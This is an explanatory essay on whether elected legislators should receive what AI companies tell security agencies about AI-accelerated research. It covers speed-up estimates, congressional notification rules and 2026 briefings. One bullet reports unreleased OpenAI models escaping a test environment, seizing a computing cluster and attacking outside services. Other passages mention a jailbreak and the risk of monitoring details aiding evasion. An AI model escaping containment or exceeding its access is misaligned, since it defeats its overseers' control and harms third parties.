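# Should legislatures be told what security agencies learn about AI acceleration?

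## What agencies learn about AI acceleration, and which legislators could be told

AI acceleration is when AI systems speed up AI research and development by doing part of the work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write research code and run experiments, often with models they have not released to customers. These companies know before anyone else how fast their research is moving. They may share some of what they know with security agencies, as American companies did in 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government codes.

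Whether to tell elected legislators the same things is a separate decision. Under executive-only disclosure, only the president or government and the security agencies receive the information. Under legislative inclusion, at least some elected legislators also receive it, in secret if necessary. The US Congress has long had rules for sharing secrets with a few of its members, but it wrote them for espionage and secret operations abroad, and they are poorly suited to a private company's research.

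### Which research tasks AI does

The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how AI agents contribute to research. These agents, which are models that carry out a task with little supervision, write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

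The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published a report on automated AI research in 2026, distinguishes software engineering from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. The length of the engineering tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people need for them, has doubled roughly every seven months. The evidence on research taste is less clear. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models made a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, made a 23% improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

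A harder test gave a different result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Models already do much of the work of AI R&D, but this result suggests that people who can invent new methods are still valuable.

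### What the speed-up factor measures

The research speed-up factor is how many months of ordinary-pace progress a company makes in one calendar month. At a factor of two, a year's progress takes six months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that at a factor of ten, it takes about five weeks.

The factor measures progress in what the models can do, not how much faster the staff work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. It treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three to double the total to four. Allowing for other starting assumptions and uncertainty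 about AI's share, Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.

Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental computing does not grow faster, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra very tentatively raises this to about ten, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. One legislator could therefore hear "twelve times" and another "twice" about the same laboratory in the same month.

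Other figures need the same care. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, but still infers that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the sample size and framing of the report's staff survey, and noted that people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

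### How large the speed-up is

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

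The estimate of "twice" is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica says the benchmark analysis gives 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Most of the tasks behind these numbers have clear right answers, and messier work may be speeding up less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, still called it unclear how much automation would accelerate AI research.

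Outsiders who rely on released products can miss the acceleration. IFP notes that in August 2026, independent benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz explains that this is compatible with acceleration inside the companies. A chart of public models shows the old rate of progress apart from a single jump at Mythos, and the line bends upward only when the chart includes unreleased models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

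METR saw more than other outsiders but could publish only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed somewhat. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

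### What a company could tell an agency

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a table of things that developers could report about the models they use internally. Together with IFP's list, it suggests what an agency might receive:

- Capability results, such as the scores of unreleased models on tests of AI research, and any field, cyber-attack for instance, in which they are well ahead of what the public can use.
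- The share of research that AI does. A company could report which tasks it hands over, whether models run for minutes or for days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Estimates of the speed-up factor, with the evidence that METR had to leave out.
- Incidents. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.
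- Thefts and attempted thefts of research secrets or of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. IFP expects foreign intelligence services to want both more as automation advances.

Some of these items are more sensitive than others. A description of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, whereas IFP thinks the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical metrics. An agency also cannot assume that the information it receives is complete. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can examine them, though they think the incentive to mislead is weak.

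### Who could be told

Once an agency has the information, it or the president can withhold it from legislators, share it with some or all of them, or make it public. The US system has names for most of these levels of disclosure.

| Audience | Legislators who know | Basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No legislator | None | Executive-only disclosure |
| Gang of Four: the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees | 4 | Custom, without a statute |
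| Gang of Eight: the same four and the party leaders of both chambers | 8 | Statute since 1980, for covert action only |
| The full House and Senate intelligence committees | A few dozen | The ordinary rule for intelligence activities and covert action |
| All members, in closed session | Up to 535 voting members | Each chamber may close its doors |
| The public | All | Mostly the company's own choice |

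Briefing a few dozen legislators instead of eight does more than add people, because committees have staff and hold hearings. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) complain that members of the Gang of Eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues.

### The rules on notice to Congress

Limited notification, the practice of telling a few leaders instead of the full committees, is older than the committees. Congress created the two intelligence committees in the mid-1970s, after its investigations documented a pattern of misconduct by the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) describes earlier briefings of a few committee leaders as oral and often cursory. The agencies continued the practice with the new committees,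 and their leaders, known as the Gang of Four, seem to have gone along with it. Neither committee's rules mention the Gang of Four. Since 1980 its briefings have mostly concerned intelligence collection programs.

Congress put the general duty into law in 1980. Intelligence agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities and give them information about those activities, with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. In 1991 Congress extended that protection to "other exceptionally sensitive matters", giving military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts as examples. During his confirmation as director of national intelligence, James Clapper interpreted the "due regard" proviso as giving some latitude over how to inform the committees, but not over whether to inform them.

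The rules are stricter for covert action, which means secret US operations abroad meant to influence events while hiding the government's role. The president must authorise each operation in a written finding and report that finding to the committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts.

The Gang of Eight exception grew out of a 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter feared disclosure and told the committees only afterwards. Several members sympathised, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He proposed that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Later that year Congress allowed the president to limit prior notice of a covert action to the eight leaders if the president determined that this was essential to "meet extraordinary circumstances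 affecting vital interests of the United States". The president must give reasons and tell the eight about any significant changes. The Senate sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, but the Congressional Research Service found no committee rules for making that decision.

In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, House and Senate negotiators narrowed the intended use of the exception. They meant it for a covert action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know of it, and they expected the executive to restrict knowledge within its own ranks just as tightly. This standard appears in the report that accompanied the legislation, so it is evidence of what Congress meant but does not have the force of the statute.

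The last big change came in the intelligence authorisation act for 2010. The House committee wanted to move the power to limit briefings from the president to the committees. The White House objected and raised the prospect of a veto, and the House settled for the Senate's milder terms. The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice. Within 180 days, a long time in AI research, the president must either give all members of the two committees access to the finding or send them a statement of why the restriction has to continue.

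The statute also recognises the president's constitutional authority to give no prior notice at all. In that case the president must inform the full committees in a "timely fashion" once the operation has begun, and explain the delay.

None of this gives Congress a veto, and a provision that Senator Howard Baker secured in 1980 makes clear that Congress does not approve individual covert actions. Members who object can tell the president, and over time they can use Congress's control of funding, because the CIA generally pays for a new covert action from a contingency reserve that Congress replenishes each year. The eight could press for cuts, but they would first have to tell the committees what the money was for.

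### Why a company's research falls outside these rules

When a private company trains a model in its own data centre for commercial ends, that is not a government operation to influence events abroad. It needs no finding, so the Gang of Eight procedure does not apply. A president could still choose to brief the same eight people about AI acceleration, but the requirements for written reasons and a 180-day review would not apply to that briefing.

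The wider duty to keep the committees informed covers more, but it applies to the agencies' own activities. If the NSA investigates a foreign theft of model weights, or the CIA recruits a source in a Chinese laboratory, that is an intelligence activity and the committees have a claim to be told. If a company tells the NSA that its research now runs at twice the old pace, their claim is much weaker. The agency could treat the figure as background to its intelligence work and report it, or as a business matter and keep it to itself. A similar question arose when David Petraeus resigned as CIA director in 2012. The committees had heard nothing beforehand of an FBI investigation that began with a possible hacking of his email. According to the Congressional Research Service, the duty to report depended on whether the event counted as an intelligence activity. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired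 the Senate committee, wanted to know why the FBI had kept silent.

Later laws do not appear to fill the gap. IFP found in 2026 that the vast majority of the relevant information was not subject to any disclosure requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act provides for similar confidential summaries. Both are state laws about risk, and neither requires a speed-up estimate or a report to Congress. IFP adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out.

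Two federal bills pending in August 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send confidential risk summaries to the Department of Commerce, an executive department, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. That requirement is the most relevant to AI acceleration, but IFP's account of the two bills doesn't mention notifying the intelligence committees.

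Legislators can also go to the company directly. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. In Britain, a House of Commons committee has already asked for it. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The letter said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted text, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day, under the same title, to ask for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

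## The arguments for telling only the executive and for telling the legislature

No statute settles whether American legislators should hear what AI companies tell the NSA. Most people on both sides accept that some of it has to stay secret from the public. They disagree about whether to tell elected legislators, as Americans have about other government secrets since the country's founding.

### The case for executive-only disclosure

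In October 1776 word reached Philadelphia that France would secretly send arms to the American rebels. Benjamin Franklin and Robert Morris sat on the Committee of Secret Correspondence, which handled the Continental Congress's foreign contacts. They kept the news from the rest of Congress because, they wrote, it had too many members to keep secrets. Defenders of executive secrecy often cite the episode, but it is an imperfect precedent because the rebels had no separate executive, and Franklin and Morris were themselves members of Congress. The arrangement was closer to a Gang of Four briefing than to telling only the executive.

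Advocates of the Constitution of 1787 presented secrecy as one advantage of the presidency it created. In the newspaper essays now called the Federalist Papers, Alexander Hamilton credited a single executive with "secrecy, and despatch" (number 70), and John Jay used the same words about treaty negotiations (number 64). The law professor Eric Posner, reviewing Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* for *The New Republic*, writes that the founders expected a body with many members to leak because its political divisions would encourage it and nobody could say afterwards who was responsible.

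The main argument for telling only the executive is still the risk of leaks. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) is mostly critical of government concealment but accepts that when more people know a secret, more of them might talk, on purpose or by accident. They also hold more meetings and send more messages, from which an outsider can work out what is going on. Intelligence services collect and combine such clues, and even a legislator's disclosure that a briefing took place gives them one.

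Posner and another law professor, Adrian Vermeule, used the phrase "leak like a sieve" in a 2007 article on executive power. Pozen found it plausible that leaks would multiply once a second branch knew a secret, but knew of nobody, in George W. Bush's administration or outside it, who had offered even anecdotal evidence. The claim would be doubtful if most leaks came from the executive's own staff, or if leakers had talked because they had nobody to complain to. Pozen suspects that the most closely held secrets may leak more because an unhappy insider who can't take an objection to a committee may take it to a newspaper. If several hundred people at a company and an agency already know something, telling eight more also adds little risk unless those eight are unusually indiscreet.

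Another argument for telling only the executive is speed. The law professor Akhil Amar, whom Pozen quotes, notes that the presidency is the only branch designed to be always in session, and that one person holds its power. If a foreign service were copying a company's model weights, the president might have to act that night. But telling legislators is different from asking their permission. Congress has no veto over covert action, and calling eight people need not take long. To show that notice does harm, defenders of secrecy need cases in which it would have delayed an operation. Speed also can't justify a president's silence months after acting.

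Legislators and their staff are also targets for foreign spies. Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, notes that congressional staff need security clearances to see classified material, but members of Congress don't. If the executive vetted members, it would help decide who could oversee it, which raises a constitutional problem. The intelligence committees do have guarded offices, secure storage and non-disclosure rules. The risk of spying would be a much weaker argument against telling the legislature if spies had mostly obtained secrets from inside the agencies and companies that already held them.

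Finally, companies might tell agencies less if they expected the information to reach politicians who hold public hearings, since much of what they share is voluntary. Presidents similarly argue that their advisers speak less freely if Congress may later read their words. Pozen replies that candour requires secrecy only about what people said, not about the fact that they met. Everyone knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and their discussions don't seem to suffer. This reply supports announcing that briefings take place, but it gives little support for telling legislators the contents, which is what a company would mind. Anthropic's refusal to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report suggests that the worry is realistic. The best evidence against it would be companies continuing to share after legislators had been included, though a law requiring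 them to share would make their willingness irrelevant.

These reasons don't all support the same policy. The need for speed justifies waiting hours or days to tell legislators. The risk of leaks and spying justifies telling only a few of them and protecting the information well. Telling none of them is justified only if telling even a handful would be a serious danger, or if companies would stop sharing information once a single legislator knew.

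### Whether a talent for secrecy gives a right to it

Some defenders go further and claim that the president has a constitutional right, called executive privilege, to withhold information from Congress. They point to the president's roles as commander-in-chief and negotiator of treaties. Precedent also supports them, since every president has kept military and diplomatic secrets, and Congress and the courts have mostly accepted this.

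Kitrosser accepts that presidents are good at keeping secrets but denies that this entitles them to refuse a request from Congress. Hamilton and Jay were describing what a single person does well. In the same two essays, they also praise a single president as easier to hold to account, because other branches and the public can more easily discover wrongdoing. On this view, the executive can safely have a great deal of room to act in secret because Congress writes the laws it carries out, and can use them to limit secret activities or demand information about them.

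The Constitution uses the word "secrecy" only once, in a clause that requires each chamber of Congress to keep and publish a journal of its proceedings but lets it leave out the parts it judges need to stay secret. Pozen reads this as an exception to a duty of openness, and notes that one-fifth of the members present can force the chamber to record how everyone voted. Because the clause does not mention the president, one side can argue that the framers knew how to grant a power of secrecy and gave the president none, while the other can argue that the power comes with commanding an army and needed no mention.

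Supreme Court rulings support both sides. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Court recognised a presidential privilege based partly on the need for candid advice. In other cases it has held that Congress's power to investigate reaches as far as its power to legislate and spend. If Kitrosser is right, Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to hand over what AI companies tell them, and the president would have to obey. The distinction between an ability and a right seems logically sound to me, but it leaves open the practical question of whether Congress can be trusted to keep secret the information it is entitled to.

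### The case for legislative inclusion

Article I of the Constitution lets the government spend public money only when Congress has appropriated it by law. A legislator who votes for money or new powers without knowing what they are for has consented in form only. Spaulding (2008) calls this "legislating in the dark" and argues that it can hurt the president as well. A Congress that doesn't know what happened in the last crisis can't write good safeguards for the next one or grant the powers that officials will need.

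The same article requires the government to publish accounts of its spending "from time to time". A federal appeals court concluded that the framers chose those words to let Congress and the president conceal some military and diplomatic spending. That discretion belongs to both branches, which weakens the case for a president exercising it alone. But the argument from spending has little force while a company pays for its own research. It applies once an agency wants money, or a president wants new powers, because of what the company reported. Even then, secrecy would seem to have done little harm if legislators who voted without the facts later learned them and said they would have voted the same way.

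The political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out in 1999 that the public can't approve a particular secret in advance, because describing it would reveal it. But people can openly approve rules about what kinds of information officials may conceal, for how long, and whom officials must tell. Thompson called this second-order publicity. He also conceded, as Pozen notes, that with some policies even this much openness would defeat the policy's purpose.

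Immanuel Kant's older test sounds stricter. It holds that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not survive being made public. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains that the test applies to the maxim and not to the action itself, so the action can be secret. A president could announce a rule that eight legislators will receive companies' secrets and still keep those secrets from the public. A rule that no legislator may learn that such secrets exist would be much harder to defend in public.

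Another argument for telling the legislature is that legislators can't check misuse of power they have never heard of. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress before 1976 generally trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. The Senate's Church Committee then found that agencies had plotted assassinations, opened mail illegally, tested drugs on unwitting Americans and tried to blackmail a civil rights leader. The agencies had concealed all of this from Congress and the public. This period is the closest American history has come to a long trial of telling only the executive, and it went badly, although nobody can be sure that better-informed legislators would have intervened.

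One alternative is to let parts of the executive check each other. The law professor Neal Katyal proposed stronger protections for civil servants and rules that would force agencies to consult one another. Posner and Vermeule objected that a president who wanted more power would never adopt or enforce such limits. Pozen replied that many of Katyal's proposals would restrain the president's subordinates, which even a power-hungry president might welcome. If Posner and Vermeule are right, their objection also weakens the case for telling only the executive, because little would restrain a president whom legislators weren't watching.

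Including legislators might also catch mistakes. People who share a secret and an outlook tend to stop questioning one another, and those who could correct them don't know there is anything to correct. Kitrosser cites the many commentators who blamed such isolation for the acceptance of bad evidence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Officials can also misjudge whether secrecy is needed. As solicitor general, Erwin Griswold asked the courts to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" to national security from their publication. With AI acceleration, an outsider could prevent a serious misunderstanding just by asking whether "twelve times" refers to labour or to overall progress.

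The strongest evidence against telling legislatures would be a record of legislators who were told and did nothing useful. A Hoover Institution essay on the roots of weak intelligence oversight notes that most explanations since 2001 have blamed the Bush administration for withholding information. But Congress has also failed to reform itself. One committee's main reform proposal, to combine the powers to authorise and to fund intelligence, quickly failed.

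### Four measures of how deep a secret is

Comparing these arrangements requires distinguishing degrees of secrecy. Pozen calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence what they do with it. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, and four factors determine how deep they are.

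The number of people who know a secret is the most obvious consideration, but the kind of people also matters, and can matter more. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only CIA leaders and a few White House officials know, everyone who knows has similar training and loyalties. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also know, somebody will probably object that assassination is illegal, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law. Telling ten more CIA officers instead would add to the risk of a leak without adding that objection. Members of Congress also come from rival parties, and each party has a reason to expose the other's misconduct. This rivalry is probably both a source of leaks, as the founders believed in Posner's account, and a protection against unjustified concealment, as Pozen believes.

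The third measure is how much people know. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Whether the bomb was a deep secret therefore depends partly on how broadly one describes it. Legislators can also know only part of a secret, even when officials tell them a great deal, if each hears a different piece. Hathaway and colleagues, who interviewed current and former US officials, describe oversight in which different small groups of members and staff each receive part of the information about military operations, and few if any can see the whole. The same would happen if one committee heard about thefts of model weights and another heard about research speed.

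The fourth is timing. A secret can be deep at first and become shallower as more people learn of it. Pozen cares most about whether they learn of it while they can still influence the decision. If the public discovers the assassination plot the day after the prime minister dies, the plot was still a deep secret.

Pozen concludes that many shallow secrets are justifiable and very few deep ones are. The exceptions depend on surprise or on avoiding panic. Suppose the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, finds a new virus and keeps quiet while it studies the danger. That could turn out to be the right decision, but the CDC is expert in viruses and has no special skill in weighing a possible panic against people's interest in taking precautions. If it tells neither the White House nor Congress, it makes that choice for everyone.

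By these measures, a secret shared with the Gang of Eight can be deep or fairly shallow. If most members of Congress have no idea that the subject exists and the eight can't challenge what they hear, Pozen still counts the secret as deep. It becomes much shallower if many members know the gist and the eight can press their colleagues' concerns. Pozen thinks the simplest and most important reform would be to let cleared staff attend the briefings.

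### Who watches the overseers

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that telling a few legislators solves the problem. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar 2013) starts from the dilemma that national security requires secrecy, which can also hide wrongdoing. If only a few legislators are told, citizens have to trust them, and they become suspects too because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the *Claremont Review of Books*). Partisanship makes this worse. Voters can't tell whether a senator from the president's party who hears a secret and says nothing is satisfied or just loyal, or whether a senator from the other party who objects is sincere.

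Sagar, in the short essay *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013), also doesn't think that a court or expert panel could decide what Congress should see. Its members would need deep political knowledge to tell whether a president was hiding a crime or protecting a delicate negotiation from a "loudmouth" on a committee. They would have to weigh harms that nobody can measure objectively. And if they worked in secret, the public couldn't tell whether a political faction had captured them. Sagar sees confirmation in the reaction to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, when many people learned that a secret court had approved the NSA's surveillance and began to doubt the court. The intelligence committees, which act on behalf of both chambers, have had similar trouble. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that unauthorised disclosures had drawn more public scrutiny to the committees'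 oversight.

The objection is a good one, but it applies more strongly to telling only the executive. A president and a few agency heads also act out of public view, and they usually belong to one administration and share an interest in looking competent. Also telling legislators from both parties at least means that some of the people who know would gain from exposing a failure.

Five years before Sagar's book, Kitrosser suggested ways to make overseers more accountable. Officials would first tell a small group, which could vote to pass the information to a larger one. Records of the briefings would become public after a set number of years, so legislators who expected their successors to read what they had said would have a reason to ask serious questions. The Senate already has a somewhat similar procedure. Its Intelligence Committee can vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects,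 the full Senate can debate the matter behind closed doors and then vote in public without revealing the contents. But when Kitrosser wrote, neither chamber's intelligence committee had ever used its power to publish, so a threat to do so may not have worried anyone.

Sagar's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information, and legislators are unlikely to uncover what a president has decided to hide. The CIA's review of *Secrets and Leaks* also treats this control as central to the problem. Congress has tried to weaken it by law. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, traces the phrase "fully and currently informed" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and explains that Congress takes it to mean that agencies must report without being asked. That helps only if agencies comply. The executive has less control over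 information about AI acceleration, because the companies also have it and legislators can ask them for it.

Kitrosser offers two tests for choosing whom to tell. The group must be large and capable enough to understand the information, discuss it and influence what happens. It must also be small enough to limit both leaks and the fear of them, because officials who fear a leak will say less or find an excuse to say nothing. Eight leaders without staff can lack the capability they need, and all 535 voting members of Congress would almost certainly be too large a group.

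### Questions to put to each case

Whether actual legislatures have behaved as either side predicts is a matter of record. Five questions make the cases comparable:

- Who was told, and how much? A count of names is not enough. It matters whether both parties were represented, whether staff could attend, and whether anyone saw the whole picture.
- When did they learn? Notice before a decision gives legislators a chance to affect it. If notice came late, the reason matters: an operation that would have failed, or an official who preferred not to ask.
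- What could they do? They might have been able to consult experts, tell colleagues, withhold money or force a vote, or they might only have been able to listen.
- What leaked, and from whom? A leak counts against legislative inclusion only if it came from a legislator or their staff. A spy inside the programme counts against whoever hired the spy.
- Did it change anything? Legislators may have caught an error, stopped an abuse or slowed something urgent. If they were kept out, the question is what they would probably have done.

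## The United States in 2026: what AI companies told the NSA and what Congress was told

For most of 2026, American AI companies gave the NSA and other agencies information about unreleased models. They also briefed congressional staff on some of the same subjects. These disclosures are the most direct evidence available on how to share secrets about AI. A good deal is public about what the agencies heard, but very little about what legislators heard of the most sensitive findings.

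### The April briefings

In April, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI chose to release a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, each company gave the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a separate classified briefing on its model. The briefings covered what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, as well as a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

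OpenAI said that it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House. Anthropic said that it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what that meant for national security. For a few days in April, OpenAI was briefing legislators' staff and the president's staff at about the same time. In the public record for 2026, this is the closest legislators came to being fully included.

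Another briefing that week, on models with their safeguards disabled, alarmed members who attended. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said the technology needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". Their reactions suggest that a demonstration can change what legislators think is urgent, though neither produced a law by itself.

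A committee aide confirmed the classified briefings to Axios and listed their general subjects. This seems to have done no harm, since the companies also talked about the briefings and the models' hacking abilities were already public, but it is the kind of clue that defenders of secrecy worry about.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, although the Department of Defense, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and had moved in February to cut the company off. The NSA could therefore find out for itself what the model did, while committee staff had to rely on what the company chose to describe.

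Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, apparently heard something about Mythos from the NSA's director, General Rudd. Rudd used the phrase "hours, not weeks", and an alarming version of the remark reached the press. A US official then said that Warner had misunderstood. It seems that testers who already had access to a classified network broke into systems faster when they used Mythos. That is a much narrower claim than saying the model could break in on its own. Technical staff or a written summary would help prevent such mistakes.

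### Executive Order 14409 and the suspension of two models

President Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints. But by May, the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to a model before its release, and agencies could test it against classified benchmarks (standard sets of tests). Classifying a benchmark stops companies and foreign developers from training a model to pass it, but also hides from outsiders what the government considers dangerous.

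On 12 June the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a later letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all users worldwide.

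The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, after its own discussions with the administration.

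The suspension shows why defenders of executive power value speed. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the department first feared, waiting for a congressional hearing would have been foolish. But telling a few committee leaders on the afternoon of 12 June would not have delayed the order, and there was plenty of time to explain it in the eighteen days that followed.

### The senators' letter and the Super Intelligence Force

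On 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. By then the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but they objected to a process that companies and customers could neither see nor predict.

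The senators based their claim to information on Congress's delegation of export control powers to the executive, not on the intelligence laws. They argued that an executive using delegated power must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures". This argument is broader than the rule that intelligence agencies must keep two committees informed. It covers the Commerce Department, which is not an intelligence agency, and how officials make decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Its weakness is that the senators could only state it in a letter. As members of the minority, they could ask for an answer within thirty days but couldn't compel one.

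They asked nine questions and wanted unclassified replies, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what standards the administration applied, which agencies judged the risks, what part the NSA played, and how a company could challenge a decision. More pointedly, they asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company, "formally or informally", to modify a model, including when they raised the possibility of export controls if it refused. If officials did this, companies had less freedom to refuse than the review's voluntary status implied.

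Warner, who signed the letter, belongs to the Gang of Eight. If he had received a full account of the NSA's part in reviewing models, he would have had little need to ask about it. But senators sometimes ask in public for what they have already heard in secret, so that they can discuss the answer. The letter makes it likely that the administration had told Congress too little about its procedures, but it doesn't prove that the administration had told the committee leaders nothing.

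The senators also argued that secrecy itself does harm, because customers who cannot tell whether the government will suddenly withdraw an American model may choose a Chinese one. After the June order, the share price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and one share price is weak evidence, but the senators' argument doesn't depend on it.

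In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a body named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The choice moved AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies Clayton oversees. In principle this could help Congress, since the intelligence committees can demand more from the director than from most White House advisers. It could also extend the agencies' secrecy to more of AI policy.

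### What the companies found out about encryption

Most of the encryption that protects banking, messages and official secrets relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is so slow that nobody can do it for numbers of the size in use. The widely used RSA system depends on that problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different one. If somebody finds a much faster way to solve such a problem, every system that relies on it becomes weaker at once. Repairing the software will not help, so the systems' owners have to switch to encryption based on other mathematics. The main replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers.

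In the summer of 2026, companies began telling the government that AI might produce such methods sooner than expected. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google spoke privately to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

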